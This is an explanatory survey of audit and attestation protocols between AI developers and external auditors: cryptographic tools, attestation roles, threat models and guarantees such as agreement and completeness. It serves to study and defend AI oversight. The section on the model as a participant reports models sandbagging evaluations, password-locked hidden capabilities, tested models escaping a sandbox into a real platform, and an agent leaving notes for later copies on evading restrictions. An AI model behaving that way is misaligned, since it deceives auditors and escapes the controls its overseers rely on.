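# Audit and attestation protocols between AI developers and external auditors

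## What passes between a developer and an auditor, and the tools for checking it

In an external audit of an AI developer, an outside organisation, the auditor, checks statements the developer makes about its models and its conduct. Regulators, customers, insurers and members of the public then act on the auditor's conclusion, usually without seeing what it is based on, so the literature calls them relying parties. An audit protocol specifies who sends what to whom, in what order and with what proof. Many protocols use attestation, in which a machine or an organisation signs a statement that others can check.

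*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates two activities within an audit. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the company that runs it. The paper argues that both need deep access to information that is not public. An outsider who can only send questions to a public service learns how that service answers, but not what it took to train the model or which other versions the company keeps for its own use. Developers have good reasons for withholding some of this information, including trade secrets, privacy law and the danger of helping someone misuse the system, so auditors have to request it from them.

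Audits vary in how much their results rely on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues grade them by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL-1 audit typically takes weeks, and the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 audit takes months and draws mainly on evidence the auditors have gathered directly, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 should catch even determined, well-funded deception, but in January 2026 the group thought neither was feasible yet. Figures for computing use are a particular weakness, and auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take them on trust.

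Much of this programme first came together in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. Brundage and colleagues observed that companies had published many ethical principles but given outsiders little means of checking whether they followed them. They asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. They used "verifiable" loosely and did not expect mathematical proof. Their ten proposals included third-party auditing, audit trails that log the steps in a system's design, testing and operation, and secure hardware for the specialised chips on which AI runs. OpenAI, where several of the authors worked, wrote in its summary of the report that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

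### One exchange, from claim to reliance

Suppose that developer D has built a model M and engages auditor A. D makes three claims:

1. A compute-use declaration: D trained M with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, an operation being one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.
2. An evaluation result: M scored 12 percent on A's 500-question test of a dangerous capability, which is to say that it answered 60 questions correctly.
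3. A model identity claim: M is the model that D's customers get.

D first puts these claims in writing, precisely enough that they could be shown to be false, and then supplies evidence. D might support the computing claim with logs of which chips ran, for how long and on what job. It might support the test score with a transcript of M's 500 answers, or let A run the test. For the identity claim, it needs evidence that the model on its customer-facing servers is the one that was tested.

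A checks each case differently. A can add up the logged operations and compare the total with the capacity of D's known hardware. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that if a company has more computing power than it reported using, the auditor may have found an unreported activity. A can also mark the 500 answers again, or compare the tested model with the one in service. A then publishes a conclusion, which should state the audit's scope, the level of assurance and the conditions under which the finding stops being valid, since D may change its system the following week. Sensitive details may go only to D's board or a regulator, with a shortened version for everyone else.

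Finally, someone relies on it, such as a hospital buying access to M or an insurer setting a premium. Neither has seen the logs or the transcript, so both are fully exposed to any flaw in the evidence that A missed. Much also depends on the identity claim. If customers get some other model, the training figure and the 12 percent may both be true without describing the product the hospital bought.

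### The basic tools

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. D will have many checkpoints and variants of M, so its three claims need to refer to one particular file, not just to the product name "M".

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its *hash*, which can serve as the file's name. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. D can therefore publish the hash of M while keeping M secret, and anyone who later hashes a file and gets a different string knows that the file is not M. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses the same property for software, issuing an audit verdict together with a hash of source code that stays private.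 If D rounds off M's weights to save memory, the new file has an entirely different hash, no matter how similarly it behaves.

A *commitment* fixes a value without revealing it. To commit to a value *x*, D picks a random number *r*, publishes the hash *c* = H(*x*, *r*), and later reveals *x* and *r* so that others can recompute *c*. The random number matters when *x* is easy to guess. A test of 500 questions has only 501 possible scores, so without *r* anybody could hash them all and see which one matched. Commitments also let an auditor sample records fairly. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training runs, the company running the training posts commitments to its records before a random draw decides which stretches of the run the checkers will examine. D could do the same with M's training logs. It could then no longer alter them unnoticed after learning which days A had picked, but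 A could not tell from the commitment whether D had falsified them beforehand.

To make a *digital signature*, the signer marks a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the mark. D signs its claims so that it cannot disown them later, and A signs its conclusion so that D cannot edit it. A signature shows who signed a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. It also matters what the signature covers. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) has the producer sign statements about training data, code and settings together with the hash of the finished model file, so that no one can detach the statements and present them as describing another file.

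A *nonce* is a random number that the auditor uses only once. The auditor sends it to the developer's machine, which has to include it in its signed reply. A reply recorded last month will contain the wrong number, so the auditor can tell that it is old.

*Public-key encryption* lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key so that only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. The secret key can be kept solely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that should keep its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. A can then send its 500 questions to a computer in D's building without letting D read them, and D can load M's weights there without showing them to A.

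A *transparency log* is a public record that people can only add to, and anyone can detect changes to existing entries. If the developer logs the model's hash on the day of the audit, it cannot later claim that the auditor tested a different model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency log the hashes of its approved model, scoring rubric and prompt template when it adopts its policy, so that it cannot later redefine the correct set-up.

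*Remote attestation* is a signed report from a machine's hardware that identifies the software the machine has loaded. The report contains a hash of that software, called the *measurement*, which A compares with the value it expects. In the example, A can use attestation to check that a server in D's data centre loaded A's test program and the file whose hash D published. How the hardware produces the report, and how reliable the report is when D owns the machine, are separate questions.

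A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. D could in principle prove that the weights it committed to give 60 correct answers on A's test, and A would learn nothing further about the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask for the value of any function they choose. According to the survey, training is orders of magnitude more complex to prove than a model's ordinary operation, so the scheme is still far from practical for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

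### The tools in combination

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these pieces into a single procedure, which would work as follows in the example. A computer with a TEE starts up from publicly available software and generates a new key pair. Its hardware signs an attestation covering the software and the public key. D and A each check the signature and compare the software's measurement with the published value. If these match, D encrypts M's weights to that key, and A encrypts its test program and questions to it. The program runs inside the TEE and outputs one figure, 12 percent. The hardware then signs a statement linking that figure to the hash of M and the hash of the test, and the statement goes into a transparency log.

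When a customer later wants to use M, a second TEE fetches the log entry, hashes the weights that D loads into the TEE, and stops if this hash differs from the one in the entry. The customer receives each answer with an attestation that links it to the model, the question and the audit score.

That covers the evaluation result and the model identity claim, but not the compute-use declaration, because D finished training before the TEE was switched on. The version that Schnabl and colleagues built is also expensive. They ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with compressed weights, on ordinary processors at Amazon, and paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). The same number of processor cores without the protection cost $2.61, and a graphics chip cost $0.12. They expect graphics chips with built-in isolation to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor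 of five. The audit also depends on everyone involved trusting the maker of the secure hardware, which the contract between D and A doesn't mention.

### Who does what in an attestation

The usual vocabulary for these parties comes from *RFC 9334 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, announced it in January 2023. Its status is informational, though people often call it a standard. It defines roles and messages but prescribes no particular protocol. Five of its roles matter most here.

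| Role | Contribution | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | D's server, on which M runs |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | Auditor A |
| Relying party | Decides what to do in the light of the result | The hospital, the insurer or a regulator |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The manufacturer of the server's processor |
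| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good values for comparison | A for the test program; D for the hash of M |

(Two further roles belong to whoever writes the rules by which the verifier and the relying party judge what they receive. And a "claim" in RFC 9334 is a single item of information inside the evidence, such as a measurement, which is much narrower than D's three claims.)

The attester is D's server, not D. The scheme depends on this separation because A has no reason to trust D's claims about itself, but has some reason to trust statements from a processor whose signing key D cannot extract and whose manufacturer vouches for it. D has to fix the reference hash in the last row of the table at the time of the audit, preferably in a transparency log. If D could choose it at the moment of the check, D could supply the hash of whatever was running, and the comparison would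 always succeed.

A verifier can give a more detailed answer than yes or no. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) suggests "attested" for evidence that matches the reference values, "contested" for evidence that doesn't match, and "expired" for evidence that is too old to rely on or was signed with a lapsed key. If D's server reported a hash other than M's, the result would be contested, and A could ask about the discrepancy. A nonce only partly guards against expired evidence. It shows that the machine signed after A sent the number, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older and that the signer has to make sure they still hold.

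The evidence can also take more than one route. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, D's server sends its evidence to A and gets back a signed result, which D can store and show to any customer who asks. In the background-check model, the customer receives the evidence, passes it to A without interpreting it, and gets the result directly from A. The passport model saves A much work and keeps the raw evidence away from customers, but the result a customer sees may be old. An audit report that D posts on its website is a kind of passport, so its readers have to ask when A issued it and whether D has changed the model since.

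## The parties and what each could do wrong

Besides D and A, the hospital in the example depends on the owner of the test questions, the owner of the computers that run M, and the maker of the chips, which may all be separate organisations. *Cove*, a framework for linking confidential computations into a single audit, assumes that weights, code and test data belong to parties who distrust one another and cannot reveal what they hold. The table lists what each party has to protect and how it could do harm. One organisation can occupy several rows, since auditors often write their own questions and a large developer may own its data centres.

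| Party | What it wants protected | What it could gain by cheating or leaking | What it can technically do | Possible partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer D | Weights, training methods, sales | A good result without the cost of earning it | Run any software on its machines, write the logs, choose which model to show | Auditor, cloud host, owner of the test data |
| Team or employee within D | Job, bonus, reputation | A met deadline, a hidden mistake, money for a secret | Use internal keys, change records before managers see them | Rival, attacker, auditor |
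| Auditor A | Its methods and its good name | Repeat business, or a rival's money | See secrets, supply code that runs beside M, write the conclusion | D, a rival of D |
| Owner of the test data | The questions and answers | A fee for leaking them, or knowledge of what M can do | Choose the questions and the marking key | D, auditor |
| Cloud host | Its customers' trust | A large customer's business, data worth selling | Copy traffic, stop a machine or restore it to an earlier state | D, a government |
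| Chip maker | Signing keys, chip designs | Sales, official favour | Vouch for a chip that does not protect its contents | A government, D |
| Operator of the verification service or log | Its signing key and reputation | Fees from those who want a clean record | Pass bad evidence, leave out an entry, show readers different versions | D |
| Regulator | Its enforcement plans | Secrets useful to its own country, or cover for a bad approval | Compel access, set the scope | Auditor, domestic developers |
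| Customer | Its prompts and data | A cheap imitation of M | Send many questions and record the answers | A rival of D |
| Outside attacker | Its identity | Weights, test questions, a forged result | Intercept messages, steal passwords | Employee, a government |
| Model M | Nothing need be assumed | Nothing need be assumed | Answer differently under test, use any tool within reach | Other copies of M |

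### Inside and around the developer

An employee's mistake can lead a company to make a false claim in good faith. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes an xAI employee who left an access key on a public code-sharing site. The key gave access to at least 60 private models. A security firm warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when the firm told xAI's security team. If an auditor had asked xAI's managers in April whether outsiders could access the company's unreleased models, the managers might sincerely have answered no.

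Employees can also be the auditor's best source. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A protocol that treats D as a single party does not account for an employee who knows that D's claim is false and wants to tell A.

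Cloud hosts may leak without knowing it. The security researcher HD Moore planted unique passwords and links in nearly two million requests to AI services. He sent each secret once, to a single provider, so that any later use would point to the source. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, describes signs of compromise at three or more hosting providers. Intruders had reused hundreds of the planted secrets, some within hours. If A's 500 questions passed through such a host unencrypted, A would have to assume that strangers had them.

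The chip maker is harder to check than the host. A's confidence in an attestation depends on the chip maker's signature, so A cannot use the attestation to check the chip maker. The operator of a transparency log has less freedom to cheat, but it could still show A and the hospital different versions of the log without being caught until they compare copies.

### When the suspect owns the machines

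Ordinary network security protects two honest ends of a connection from somebody in between. When a customer logs in to a bank, for example, neither is trying to falsify the balance. In an audit, one end of the connection is D, whose honesty is in question. If D sends A a false log over a secure connection, the log arrives exactly as D wrote it.

D can also anticipate the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted what it found in Japan. The regulators' searches then returned fewer scams, although Meta had not started systematically screening its advertisers. Meta did not have to break into anything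 or forge a record, because it owned the system and could see the searches.

D usually pays A. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators also face possible conflicts of interest, and that year's disputes over funding and independence were largely about this. If A distrusts D's logs, it has to ask D for better ones; it can't go elsewhere, as a bank's customers can if they distrust the bank's security.

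### Grades of adversary

How much evidence A needs depends on how far the other side would go to cheat. A careless party makes mistakes and loses records but does not try to deceive. A covert party cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. A fully malicious party will break any rule of the protocol, whatever the risk. A state-backed party may be just as ruthless and can also use intelligence services, laboratories and legal powers over other companies.

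Cryptographers have defined some of these kinds of misbehavior exactly. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell describe a covert adversary that lies between the two traditional models, semi-honest and malicious. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything. Protocols that protect against malicious parties were often too slow to use, and a business competitor could not be assumed to be semi-honest. A covert adversary may deviate in any way, but the protocol guarantees that honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, the deterrence factor.

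The guarantee has to apply per attempt to cheat, because a party that cheats in one run out of a hundred can be caught in at most one run out of a hundred, and no protocol could promise to expose it in half of all runs. The guarantee also does not rule out successful cheating. A covert party that is not caught may learn a secret or distort the result.

In return, the protection takes only about twice as much work as protection against semi-honest parties, under the weakest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition. In their basic construction, one side prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens one at random to check it before using the remaining copy. If one copy is bad, the check has an even chance of finding it, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε rises to 9/10.

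*Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a useful addition, a certificate that proves to anyone that a particular party cheated and keeps the honest parties' data private. Without the certificate, A could accuse D falsely, or D could deny a true accusation, and the hospital could not tell which had happened.

The AI Assurance Levels follow a similar progression. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to expose negligence and cherry-picked test results, but not undisclosed training runs. AAL-3 would still miss corrupted hardware supply chains. They envision AAL-4 as meeting the needs of a possible treaty between the United States and China, which might include surprise inspections, destroying sample chips to look for tampering, and rewarding employees who report hidden computing.

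### One transcript against each grade

Suppose M really answers 100 of A's 500 questions correctly, or 20 percent, but D hands over a signed transcript that shows 60 correct answers and includes the hash of M.

If D has been careless, the transcript may well be enough to find the mistake. Perhaps an engineer tested an older checkpoint, or the marking program miscounted. A can check for the first by comparing the hash in the transcript with the one D published, and for the second by marking the answers again. These checks reveal the mistake because nobody has tried to make the records agree.

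A covert D would have changed 40 correct answers into wrong ones and signed the altered transcript. The hash is right and the marking adds up. A now needs something that D did not supply, such as M's answers to some of the same questions, obtained through D's public service under another name. Godinot and colleagues give a formula for how well such check questions work. If D alters *m* of *n* answers, A holds *k* check questions, and each has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching D is

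1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

Here *m* is 40 and *n* is 500. With 20 check questions that D cannot recognise, A catches the fraud about 81 percent of the time, and with five about 34 percent. Cheating pays on average if the gain, multiplied by the chance of escape, exceeds the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of being caught. With five check questions, D would come out ahead once the gain exceeded about half the loss. With 20, the gain would have to be more than four times the loss. (The formula comes from audits of yes-or-no decisions. A language model may word its answer differently each time or refuse a dangerous question in public, so A would have some false alarms to sort out.)

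Small frauds are much harder to catch this way. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 queries, a company could hide a one-percentage-point difference in how it treats two groups of equal size by changing only two answers. With 20 check questions, the chance of detection would be below 10 percent.

A fully malicious D either accepts the risk or makes *q* close to zero, as Meta could do with the regulators' search terms. The same 20 questions then prove nothing, so A has to run the test where D cannot change the answers, for instance inside a TEE with an attestation of the result.

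That attested result would be weak evidence if the adversary were a state that could compel the chip maker to vouch for a false report or could open the chip in a laboratory. The section on hardware covers how hard physical attacks on such chips are. One company can also belong to different grades for different claims. It may keep sloppy computing records with no wish to falsify them, yet be strongly tempted to adjust a test score that decides whether it can sell its product.

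### The auditor as a threat

AI companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, according to people familiar with talks in autumn 2026 who are cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone placed at one developer from working at another at the same time. In a pilot review that summer, OpenAI accompanied two visiting researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. Such supervision protects the developer's secrets, but it also lets the developer see what the auditor is looking for.

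Outsiders with a legitimate login have already caused one serious leak. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a contractor's employee who used that position to reach a restricted Anthropic model, then let colleagues in. The group guessed the model's location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from a breach at another supplier. An auditor's staff would have similar opportunities, though this worker was not an auditor. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, covers tampering and the use of models as weapons as well as theft.

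The auditor's tests can also do damage, sometimes by accident. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts how the testing company Irregular set up a supposedly isolated exercise for an OpenAI model on a network that could reach the internet. An invented target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site. Anthropic checked more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems through an outside company's test environment.

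A hostile auditor could hide a search for secrets among its questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a hypothetical state that tests whether another state's model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns of a military weakness. D could ask to see all the questions first, but then it could prepare M for them. Harack and colleagues suggest using neutral assessors, or replacing some secret questions at random with public ones to see whether the test still behaves as its owner declared. They do not regard the problem as solved, because whoever does the checking would also have to be checked.

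Limiting the audit's output helps only a little here. Schnabl and colleagues run the audit program in a sandbox, a closed-off space within the TEE, and release only a single aggregate result. A score between 0 and 500 carries at most about nine bits of information, which is far too little to leak M's weights but enough to reveal whether M knows the camouflage pattern, since that takes only one bit.

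Finally, A could invent a finding or soften one, and softening need not involve outright dishonesty. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which draws on Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived, but a reader who sees only the final text cannot judge whether that is true. If A attaches attested results, a reader can check the numbers, though not how much weight A gave them.

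### The model as a participant

A language model may answer differently when it is being audited, because its answers depend on everything in the input, including signs that the input is a test. Researchers have found models that underperform in evaluations, so a protocol has to treat M as a participant whose behaviour may depend on the audit. This holds whether or not M has intentions.

D may also have produced the behaviour deliberately. Harack and colleagues describe a model whose dangerous abilities stay hidden unless the user enters a password known only to the developer. It is unclear whether experts with full access could reliably find such a lock. Whether or not D acted deliberately, the attestation would be correct, since M did give those 500 answers, but the 12 percent would understate what M can do. Harack and colleagues therefore treat any measured capability as a lower bound.

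Models that can use tools can also affect the systems around the test. In the Hugging Face incident, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox around 9 July and entered the platform's systems two days later. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation*, OpenAI took roughly ten days to trace the activity to its own testing. Its staff made the connection from system logs. If the models had been able to alter those logs, D and A could both have been relying on false evidence that neither of them had created.

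Copies of a model can also pass information to one another. Mondaq cites a Reuters report that an agent in earlier tests left notes for later versions of itself on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Schnabl and colleagues give each user session a new virtual machine with empty memory and no permanent storage, which removes one place where a model could leave such notes.

### Collusion

Most protections assume that certain parties do not collude. If the owner of the test data gives D the questions in advance, D can train M to fail them, and even an honest auditor with perfect hardware will certify the result. If D and the log operator work together, they can show A a record of one model and D's customers a record of another. Brundage and colleagues assume at AAL-3 that at least one auditor is honest and competent, and they concede that collusion among several parties could defeat the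 audit. At AAL-4 they want several independently chosen teams with no shared dependencies.

Sometimes one company holds roles that a protocol needs to keep separate. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon both hosts the computers and makes the secure hardware that attests to them, so it could cheat without colluding with anyone. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. A relying party that required matching results from all the makers' hardware would be fooled only if all of it failed. But M's weights would then sit in several TEEs, and breaking any one of them could leak the weights. D would therefore want fewer makers involved than the hospital would.

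### What published threat models assume away

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what attackers can do and who can be trusted. Schnabl and colleagues consider attackers on the network, who can intercept, change or forge messages, and attackers with physical or privileged access, who can copy memory, restore a machine to an earlier state or infer secrets from its power use and timing. They trust the hardware maker and leave out denial of service, in which an attacker stops the system from working. Cryptographers often exclude these attacks, but in an audit D may control the server's power. If the server fails every time A arrives, it has produced no false evidence, but A still needs a rule for what to conclude from the missing result. The published protocols also omit details of how to prevent replays, which a working system would need.

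A different design puts an openly available language model inside a TEE as a go-between. D and A both sign a plan, the model reads D's private records, and only the agreed answer comes out. The two sides distrust each other, and each may try to learn more than agreed or steer the model off the plan, but neither wants to be caught, so they are effectively covert adversaries. The assumption that they fear being caught matters because either side can practise on its own copy of the model until it finds an input that misleads the model. Filters may catch such an input, and the threat of a lawsuit is meant to deter attempts that the filters would miss, but it would not deter a party that had stopped caring about its reputation. The design also assumes that the hardware is sound and that the model judges ordinary inputs faithfully. It cannot check records that D never puts into the TEE.

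Other designs make different assumptions about the parties. Godinot and colleagues assume a malicious company that will falsify any answer, but also a regulator that can impose the protocol on it. No voluntary auditor has that power. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a scheme for checking custom training of private models, assumes that the provider may control everything outside the TEE and know exactly how the checks work. But the customer has to accept the provider's published hash of the original model as the starting point, so the scheme won't detect anything already wrong with that model.

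*IMMACULATE* (2026) assumes the mildest opponent, a company that cheats to save money by substituting a cheaper model or overstating the number of tokens it bills for. It treats the auditor as fully trusted and excludes substitutions that would raise the company's computing costs. That exclusion seems reasonable for a billing dispute. In a safety audit, however, D might pay for extra computing to keep a profitable model on sale, so A would most need to catch the substitutions that the scheme excludes.

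## What the exchange must guarantee

A's finding on the evaluation result is that D's model M scored 12 percent on A's test. This finding can be false in several ways even when every message A received looks in order. Each guarantee defined here rules out one of those ways, and its purpose is easiest to see by supposing that it alone is missing.

### Where evidence comes from and what it is about

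Authenticity means that every message A accepts as D's came from D, or from D's machine if the machine's key signed it. M's hash is public, so anybody can write it at the top of a transcript. Without authenticity, a rival could send A a transcript in which "M" gets 100 questions right, and A would conclude that D had reported 20 percent.

Integrity means that the reader can detect any change made to a record after its author produced it. Suppose D's machine sends 100 correct answers and someone on D's network changes the figure to 60 on the way. A would conclude that M scored 12 percent. Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an early entry breaks all the later ones. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for such a log, describes two limits. Someone who controls the storage can alter an entry and recompute the chain undetected, unless an outsider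 holds a copy of the latest hash. The chain also covers only what somebody recorded, which may have been untrue from the start.

How much integrity A needs therefore depends on whom it suspects. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it survives. Grade 0 is an AI system's account of itself, and grade 1 is a log that the system cannot alter but its provider can. Grade 2 evidence survives tampering after someone has committed to it, because an outside witness holds the hash. Grade 3 evidence also survives fabrication before that commitment, because attested hardware produced it. The transcript in which D changed 40 answers before signing would still pass every check at grade 2.

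Binding ties a piece of evidence to one subject. Sardar (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, expresses it as a correlation in which, if one side records the pair (*x*, *y*) and the other records (*x*, *z*), then *y* = *z*. Sardar applies this to connections, so two parties who hold the same evidence must be on the same connection. In the example, *x* could be a score report and *y* the hash of the model it describes. If the report contained only "A's test, 12 percent, today", D could run the test on an older, weaker checkpoint, and A would attribute the score to M.

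The binding must also cover the test settings, since the model may score differently if it can write longer answers or try each question twice. *Attestable Audit* ties the report's verdict to both the private code and a public audit configuration, because nobody can interpret the verdict without knowing which checks produced it.

Strict binding would make D repeat work even after a harmless update. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which uses zero-knowledge proofs for audits, ties each proof to a hash of everything that defines the computation, so any recompilation, recalibration or change of parameters invalidates all earlier proofs. The proofs also concern a rounded version of the model, with relative errors of up to one part in a thousand, so an auditor has to check that the rounding doesn't affect the claim.

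Freshness means that D's machine produced the evidence for this exchange. An old result can mislead A even though it may still be true for the same model and the same test. If A asks for a second run to see whether 12 percent was a fluke, and D sends the first result again, A would count one run as two. The harm is plainer with the identity claim, because a report from March shows what D's server had loaded in March, and A would take it to describe June.

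### Agreement between the auditor and the machine

A single condition, which cryptographers call agreement, combines most of these guarantees. Let *m* be the hash of the model, *t* the hash of the test with its settings, *r* the result and *n* the nonce. Accept(D, *m*, *t*, *r*, *n*)@*i* means that A accepts these values at time *i*, and Run(D, *m*, *t*, *r*, *n*)@*j* means that D's attested machine completes a run with them at time *j*. The protocol has to ensure that, for all values and all times *i*,

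The exchange must guarantee that every Accept(D, *m*, *t*, *r*, *n*) event follows a Run event with the same five values, and that Accept does not occur with those values at any other time.

In words, whenever A accepts a result from D, D's attested machine has already completed a run with the same model, test, result and nonce. A never accepts the same set of values twice, so each acceptance rests on a separate run. "Run" must mark the end of the test, because if it marked only the signing, D could attach a new nonce to an old score and still satisfy the formula.

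*A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (Lowe, 1997) ranks conditions of this kind by strength. The weakest, aliveness, would guarantee only that D's machine has completed some run at some time, perhaps of another test for another auditor. Weak agreement adds that the machine recorded A as the other party, but A might still receive 12 percent when the machine computed 20 percent. Non-injective agreement adds that both sides hold the same values, but one run could still support several acceptances. Injective agreement requires a separate run for each acceptance.

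Lowe's properties from weak agreement upwards also require the machine to identify A, which an audit usually doesn't need. The part of a machine that signs attestations is deliberately simple and may answer anyone who sends it a nonce. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson define versions without that requirement in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* and match them to attacks on attestation. Aliveness prevents one device from posing as another, one-way non-injective agreement prevents tampering with the measurement, and one-way injective agreement prevents replay. The formula above adds a time order to one-way injective agreement.

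Wilson and colleagues prove that if attackers can block messages, the time order follows from the rest of the formula. Suppose a protocol sometimes let A accept a result before the run took place. An attacker could then block every message after the acceptance and prevent the run. A would have accepted a run that never happened, which the rest of the formula forbids.

The formula does not require the run to be recent. D could run the test while its machine was in order, store the answer, tamper with the machine, and hand over the stored answer when A asked. An unpredictable nonce prevents this, because no run could have used *n* before A chose it. Sardar therefore asks for one-way non-injective agreement when the evidence must be intact, and for the recent, injective version when it must be fresh. Software tools can check whether a protocol meets such conditions.

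Agreement on *r* doesn't guarantee that M would get the same score again, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. M might score 12 percent today and 13 tomorrow. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* explains that binding shows that a particular outcome came with a particular state of the machine, but not that this was the only outcome the model could have produced.

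### What ran, and what else ran

The formula requires a run for every acceptance, but it doesn't require A to accept, or even see, every run. If D tests M ten times and submits the lowest score, A's acceptance matches a real and recent run, and the formula holds. If M had an independent 12 percent chance of answering each question correctly, the lowest of ten scores would average about 49 correct answers, or just under 10 percent, so A would underestimate M even though the evidence was genuine.

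A guarantee of completeness would prevent this by ensuring that every event within the agreed scope appears in the record A receives. Financial auditors have long treated completeness separately from occurrence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows this distinction from the auditing standard ISA 315, where occurrence means that the recorded events happened and completeness means that every event was recorded.

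One good record can establish a positive claim, such as "the model ran on the auditor's test and scored 12 percent." A negative claim, such as "the model never scored higher," is harder to support because it denies that a higher-scoring run exists anywhere. Signatures and attestations work only for positive claims, since they concern a message or machine that the auditor can examine. A developer could run the test once on an attested machine and again on a second machine that never reports to anyone. The auditor would receive the same messages as if the second run had not happened, so no check on those messages, however strict, could detect it.

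A claim about all actions of some kind is much easier to refute than to support. Zhao gives such a claim one of three verdicts. It is contradicted if there is one authenticated exception, even if other records are missing. It is supported only if separate evidence shows that the records cover every action and each action conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

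A hypothetical firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server that issues approvals has no matching entry. If the server's log is complete, the missing entry means that nobody approved the email, which contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so nobody can say whether an approval existed. Every external email must pass through the firm's mail gateway, so the gateway's log provides evidence of whether the records cover all of them. This log is useful because the agent does not write it.

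An auditor can make some gaps visible. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, numbers the entries on each channel it watches, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. The record's completeness is still an assumption for channels it doesn't watch. A transparency log also exposes deletions, but *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) points out that the application has to define which events must be submitted. D and A would have to agree beforehand, for instance, that every run of A's test on any version of M goes into the log, including crashed and abandoned runs.

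Records can also be partial without anyone intending it. Ghanem and Al-Bander report on a provider of verification services that made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public web addresses. The provider excluded 82 addresses because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of them, the download had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the provider's own program. A hash of the truncated content is correct and resistant to tampering, but it covers only the first eight megabytes. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) adds a sensible default, which is that a system should mark an exported record as incomplete if it cannot determine whether the record is complete.

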